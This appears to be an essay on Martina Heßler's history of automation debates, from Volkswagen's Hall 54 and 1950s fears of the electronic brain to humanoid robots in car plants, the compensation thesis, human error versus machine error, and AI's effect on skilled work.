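Volkswagen's managers began to praise workers. Production chief Hartwich said as early as 1983 that the company had learned from developing robots what a perfect being the human was. In 1986 Karl-Heinz Briam, the board member for labour, complained that one could not keep refining the apparatus and hardly think about people's place in production. Carl Hahn, who ran the company, posed for the press in 1991 in dark blue dungarees while a young worker showed him how to fit cables. Folker Weißgerber, one of the main planners of Hall 54, said in 1993 that it had been a mistake to perfect Taylorism.

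Similar ideas were spreading beyond Wolfsburg. Industrial sociologists wrote about the "human factor", and researchers in artificial intelligence argued that intelligence needs a body. One of them, Marvin Minsky, remarked that it was easier to teach a computer to play chess than to stack building blocks. In 1982 the artist Nam June Paik sent a robot for a walk in New York, where a car ran it over. Now that computers could calculate, critics of automation argued that humans were special less for their reason than for their bodies, intuition and ability to improvise. The historian of science Donna Haraway watched with "great pleasure" as Western male philosophers suddenly identified with their bodies.

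Heßler shares some of this amusement. She describes a temporary hype about humans, in which critics of automation celebrated the faulty robots and overrated people's role in production. Companies were more sober. By 1986 Volkswagen had automated 90 per cent of its press shop and 80 per cent of body construction. It kept this automation and gave up the goal of full automation only in final assembly. Fiat and General Motors had similar disappointments, and specialist journals later recommended an "adapted" level of automation. Heßler concludes that several approaches have existed side by side since the 1980s, and that error-prone robots and error-prone humans both compete and cooperate.

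Lean production may explain why the managers changed their minds just as well as Hall 54 does. Volkswagen's production managers toured Japanese plants in 1990 and, according to Jürgens, reported that productivity in assembly there was up to 300 per cent higher than in their own. They attributed about half of the gap to longer working hours and the rest to simpler and better-organised processes, not to the level of technology. Volkswagen had automated assembly partly because it believed that Japan's lead came from robots, and nine years later its own managers decided that this was wrong.

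### Robots in car assembly in 2025 and 2026

In June 2014, a guide told Heßler that Hall 54 was about 30 per cent automated, five percentage points more than three decades earlier. Since then, carmakers have begun testing humanoid robots, which can in principle take over a workstation built for a person. *BMW Group's Leipzig debut* (2026) describes one as "a team member that never tires", a quality for which the VDI journal had already praised machines in the 1950s. After a first trial in Spartanburg in the United States in 2025, BMW Group scheduled a pilot in Leipzig for summer 2026, in which the robots would work on high-voltage batteries and components.

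Others are at an earlier stage. In November, Leggett (2026) reported in *Volvo Cars trains Hexagon Robotics' humanoids for manufacturing* that Volvo had brought the same model, AEON, to its Ghent plant for training. Volkswagen's Chinese joint venture will develop and test robots for logistics, according to Monika (2026) in *UBTECH, FAW-Volkswagen partner on humanoid robots for logistics and smart manufacturing*. Toyota plans to use humanoids in its plants worldwide from 2028, according to Youd (2026) in *Toyota to deploy humanoid robots at its global plants from 2028*. In July, Huang (2026) found in *AI and robots force an auto industry reckoning* that most manufacturers still prefer machines for specific tasks and robots that work alongside people.

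Cables are still hard to automate. In *Montage von Kabelbäumen*, an article in the newspaper *VDI nachrichten*, Ciupek (2026) wrote that carmakers had so far automated little of the making and laying of wiring harnesses, though companies around Audi and Mercedes were now making great progress. This work is close to the job that Hahn had a worker show him in 1991.

The closest comparison to Heßler's screw is a station at the Chinese company Xiaomi's car plant where humanoid robots fit self-tapping nuts. According to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), they succeed 98 per cent of the time, one percentage point behind people. When humanoid robots sort console covers and fold bins in the logistics area of final assembly, they succeed 90 per cent of the time. The fastening result is far beyond the limit of the 1980s, but it still means one failure in fifty. At the speed of Hall 54,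 a single station would fail every nine to twenty-one minutes. Heßler's criterion also covers what happens after a failure, and Xiaomi's success rates don't show whether the robot or a person deals with a badly fitted nut.

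## Why the same arguments return, and how they fare with AI

In 1955 General Electric made an educational film, *This is Automation*. The company presented automation as the third industrial revolution and also, rather inconsistently, as a natural evolution of production. It promised good, cheap products for a growing population, lighter work and more leisure. It also promised secure jobs, because efficient American firms would stay competitive. Heßler's 2016 essay opens with this film because companies, managers and engineers kept using the same arguments for decades.

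Heßler argues that the promises and fears about automation have varied only slightly since the 1950s. She finds similar patterns as far back as the machine breakers and as recently as the debate about "Industrie 4.0", a German slogan of the 2010s for digitally networked factories. The two camps have not changed much either. Employers and engineers talk about prosperity and progress, while sociologists, journalists and unions talk about lost jobs and skills.

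Sometimes even the anecdotes return. In 2014 the FAZ retold the exchange between Reuther and Henry Ford II about union dues and car buyers with reference to current developments, but Heßler noticed that an anonymous union leader had taken Reuther's place. Her article on the West German debate also pairs an appeal from 1963 with one from 2014. At a union conference in 1963, a speaker wanted lawyers, doctors, sociologists and everyone else to secure people a place in an "almost perfect technical world" where they could remain human. In 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier accepted the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade with a plea for a new humanism. But Heßler describes Lanier as a rather lonely voice, whereas automation and the electronic brain had set off a wide debate in the 1950s.

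Her essay records other changes of this kind. In the 1950s the dominant reaction was horror at the idea that the mind could be replaced, while in the 1980s critics celebrated what robots could not do. Since Heßler works with examples and does not count how often each argument appeared, her evidence supports a fairly modest version of the thesis, that people draw on a lasting stock of arguments and that which ones they take seriously depends on their circumstances.

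Heßler also draws a parallel between past and present images of the machine as a slave. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee imagined a "digital Athens", where technology would do the work that slaves did in ancient Athens and so give citizens leisure. Heßler sees a striking similarity to the 1950s, when German engineers called electronics a tireless slave. But in the engineers' version the master still had a job at the control desk, while the citizens of the digital Athens have time off, a prospect that would have alarmed many commentators in the 1950s.

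### Too much leisure, then too little work

A few writers of the 1950s tried to make leisure respectable. In 1951 the VDI journal published the view that leisure was what was truly human, and an author in the union monthly praised quiet hours of self-reflection. But more writers expected leisure to cause trouble. Another union author thought it naive to believe that people would know what to do with the time, because the masses had never experienced real leisure. In 1960 the economist Edgar Salin regretted that the "Christian-Jewish concept of work" was dissolving, and considered this the most threatening unknown of automation.

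The philosopher Hannah Arendt gave this fear its best-known form in 1958. She foresaw a society of workers without work, the only activity they still knew. She considered this grave because modern society had forgotten the higher activities that might have filled the time.

The debate returned in the 1970s and 1980s, when automation had reached the factories and the economy was in trouble. In 1980 the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf wrote that the work-centred society was running out of work. German sociologists made the "crisis of the work-centred society" the theme of their 1982 congress, though with a question mark. That same year, Dahrendorf declared that there was no way back. The social philosopher André Gorz announced in 1984 that microelectronics was opening the age of the abolition of work. In 1995 the American futurist Jeremy Rifkin published a book with the "end of work" in its title.

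Demands for a basic income accompanied these forecasts, which suggests that the problem had changed more than the words used to describe it. Arendt had worried about what people would do all day, while a basic income addresses what they would live on.

### Were the fears groundless?

The opposing view is the compensation thesis, the claim that new jobs always make up for those lost to machines. Economists were already arguing about it in the nineteenth century. Marx discussed whether machinery that displaces workers always and necessarily frees enough capital to employ those same workers again.

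Employment figures from the following decades seem to support the thesis. In the magazine issue that contains Heßler's essay, the labour economists Ulf Rinne and Klaus Zimmermann reported that about 43.4 million people in Germany had work in November 2015, the most since reunification. Employees' total hours had returned to their early-1990s level. They also cited an international study of industrial robots that found no overall loss of employment, but did find signs that hours and wages had fallen for people with low and medium qualifications.

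Heßler accepts that employment rose and that the work-centred society did not end, but she does not accept that the fears were therefore irrational. She points out that when a machine takes over work, the work still exists but disappears for the people who had thought of themselves as central to it. Writers such as Dahrendorf and Gorz also argued from the standpoint of Western industrial society and mistook the decline of certain kinds of factory work for the end of work altogether. They had still noticed a real change, since occupations vanished, whole sectors shrank or grew, and some workers had skills that did not fit the new jobs.

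This is a good reply to anyone who uses the compensation thesis to dismiss individual losses. The thesis is about total employment, where a typesetter who loses a trade at fifty and a programmer who finds a first job at twenty-five cancel each other out. But the reply does not refute the thesis itself, and Heßler does not estimate how many people lost out or for how long.

Printers drew the comforting lesson from their own past. Heßler summarises a study of them by the historian Karsten Uhl in the journal issue that she introduced. Skilled printers had kept a strong position through several technical upheavals, so their union favoured new technology and underestimated the computer. Opposition appeared in the union only from the mid-1980s, when automation had already weakened the union.

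Heßler concludes that a society needs these debates even when the arguments are old, because people use them to negotiate what they want from a technology and what is feasible. The promises and fears usually don't come true as stated. Her view of the repetition is generous, since the debate may also restart from the same positions every twenty years because nobody kept a record of the last one.

### Why the arguments come back

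Heßler argues that the same arguments return because society is centred on paid work, so any machine that seems able to take over that work raises the same questions.

The economic historian Aaron Benanav has a different explanation. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he argues that talk of automation returns when the economy offers too few decent jobs. People see new machines at the same time and blame them for the shortage. Benanav blames slow growth, which he traces to worldwide overcapacity in manufacturing since the 1970s. If machines were replacing workers unusually fast, output per worker should have been rising fast, but it was rising more slowly than before. In his account, slow growth usually leads to insecure and badly paid work rather than mass unemployment.

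Benanav's explanation fits the West Germany of 1978, when *Der Spiegel* put a robot on its cover, better than that of the late 1950s, when people argued about the electronic brain despite nearly full employment. Heßler's explanation, that society centres on paid work, covers the earlier case. But the importance of paid work hardly changed between 1965 and 1975, so it cannot explain why unemployment became a much more pressing subject. Heßler herself points to the oil crises and the recession. The two accounts are compatible if the fear comes from living in a work-centred society and the labour market determines how strongly people express it.

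The promises are probably simpler to explain, because they serve the interests of those who sell or install machines. General Electric's 1955 list is a good example. East Germany is a partial exception, since a socialist state had no shareholders to please, though it did have to justify its economic plan. Martin Schwarz, another contributor to the issue that Heßler introduced, found that people in both German states called automation revolutionary and were enthusiastic about cybernetics.

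### Error-prone people and error-prone machines

The most persistent promise is that machines will remove human error. Heßler (2025), in *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* ("Sisyphus in the engine room"), traces it over two hundred years and beyond the factory, to cars, lie detectors and artificial companions. She begins with recent examples. Chris Urmson, who once led development of Google's self-driving cars, called people the last "bug" in the system. The maker of a New York café's robots advertised that they did not steal or need tips.

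Heßler argues that an error is a departure from some standard, so people who take the machine as the standard will inevitably find humans slow, moody and imprecise. She does not deny that a calculator is more reliable than a person, but she rejects the idea that human faults explain why we need machines. In her view, machines so often looked like the solution because people were habitually described by comparison with machines. She borrows the American writer Meredith Broussard's term "technochauvinism" for the belief in superior machines that goes with contempt for human abilities. Broussard associates this attitude with computers and recent decades, while Heßler finds it in the early nineteenth century.

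The argument works well for the robot in the café but less well for traffic. People would consider a fatal crash a failure even if they had never seen a machine drive. It is therefore fair to ask whether self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and a historian can't answer that by explaining where the comparison came from.

Heßler uses the figure of Sisyphus because each machine that is supposed to remove an error brings new ones, which people then have to repair, often with more machinery. She had worked on this idea before, and Alpsancar, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *Faktor Mensch*, a yearbook that contains an article by her, as a "paradoxical escalation" in which engineers treat the human as a technical source of error, compensate for it technically and so create new occasions for people to fall short. During the Second World War, American researchers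 began to see that complex machines were overtaxing their users and that designers would have to simplify them. From the 1970s, software faults and accidents in large technical systems also weakened the belief that machines were infallible.

The ideal machine of the nineteenth century was mechanical, and people admired it because it was regular and predictable and followed rules. Heßler argues that AI is a new kind of machine. Nobody can fully predict its behaviour, people cannot always recognise its mistakes, and they have to discuss afresh what counts as a technical error. Yet its advocates still praise it in the old terms. One computer scientist she quotes called AI in medicine "neutral" and said it keeps a cool head. If Heßler is right, the persistence of the argument now causes confusion, because people are recommending AI for the virtues of mechanical machines.

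Heßler does see some differences between AI and the automation of the 1950s. In the 2019 interview for BIBB, she said it was new that AI systems make decisions people can no longer follow. She also thought change had become faster than in the 1970s and 1980s, and gave translation programs as an example. People had long laughed at them but were now using them in large numbers, though she still considered good professional translators far better.

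Scharf interviewed Heßler in *Design Shows That Machines Aren't Flawless* after the book appeared. Heßler asked for "error literacy", an understanding of the kinds of mistakes AI makes and the statistical methods behind them. She thought a small note telling ChatGPT's users to double-check everything was not enough, and wanted designers to make it visible that machines can make mistakes. She also suggested that Sisyphus might leave the stone where it is, meaning that people should pause before using one complex technology to control another and consider simpler or non-technical solutions.

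Heßler's history of ideas explains less about why particular machines fail. They fail partly because they are complex, but also because operators save on maintenance and staff, which calls for a different remedy from error literacy. Many of the promises she collects come from people with something to sell, so belief in perfect machines may be less widespread than advertising for them.

### Do machines take only routine mental work?

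West German engineers reassured the public in the 1950s that automation would take over routine thinking and leave the demanding part to people. The line between routine and demanding thinking has moved often. According to Heßler, some people in the early nineteenth century doubted that even arithmetic could be done without human care and wise judgement of the results. In 2016 Rinne and Zimmermann wrote that precise and routine work was at risk, but that jobs demanding creativity, social intelligence or entrepreneurial thinking were safe, naming architects, doctors, teachers and foresters. In the same issue Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen, a sociologist of work, thought that tacit knowledge protected intellectual jobs that needed problem-solving and intuition, but added that some authors expected machine learning to overcome this barrier before long.

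Heßler's own examples count against the reassurance, although she does not draw the comparison. Her 2016 essay lists computers that wrote simple sports reports, advised financial advisers and replaced teachers. In the interview for BIBB she mentioned systems that can recognise diseases. Rinne and Zimmermann counted both teachers and doctors among the safe occupations. The systems in Heßler's examples did only part of the work, and a simple sports report may well count as routine writing. Diagnosis is harder to dismiss as routine, because recognising a disease takes years of training and is a good part of a doctor's skill.

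Hirsch-Kreinsen counted intuition as a protection, but Heßler's 2025 book cites researchers who saw it as a defect. They complained that people do science with intuition and prejudice and are too limited to find the important questions, and they considered AI clearly superior. While the engineers of the 1950s had based humans' special position partly on creative power, these researchers extend the old comparison between error-prone humans and better machines to creative work. Their complaint alone does not show that AI chooses better questions, which would need to be tested in each field.

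The engineers had also reserved supervision for people. A supervisor who cannot follow a machine's decision has little basis for accepting or rejecting it. Heßler pointed out in 2019 that people were asking in the 1950s, long before Bainbridge's paper, what would happen if pilots lost their skills by relying on the autopilot.

This line has moved so often that it is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do. Whether people will lose their jobs is a separate question, as the forecasts of the 2010s illustrate. Rinne and Zimmermann cited the well-known estimate that 47 per cent of American employees worked in occupations that machines might take over. When other researchers looked at the individual tasks within each job, the share at high risk fell to 9 per cent. Most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate, and an employer may keep a person to do them.

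Early-career mathematicians are not very confident that this will protect them. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 doctoral students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70 per cent said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen within the previous couple of months. Almost all the responses came before 6 October, well before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The survey measured expectations rather than job losses, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. Still, the respondents belong to the group that was considered safe in every earlier version of the reassurance.

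The moving line between human and machine work also weakens the compensation thesis as a forecast, though it does not refute it. In earlier waves of automation, people who lost routine work could in principle move to work that machines could not do. If machines can do much of that work too, new jobs will have to come from elsewhere, such as tasks where customers want a person or the law requires one. Rising employment up to 2015 is weak evidence that there will be enough of these jobs.
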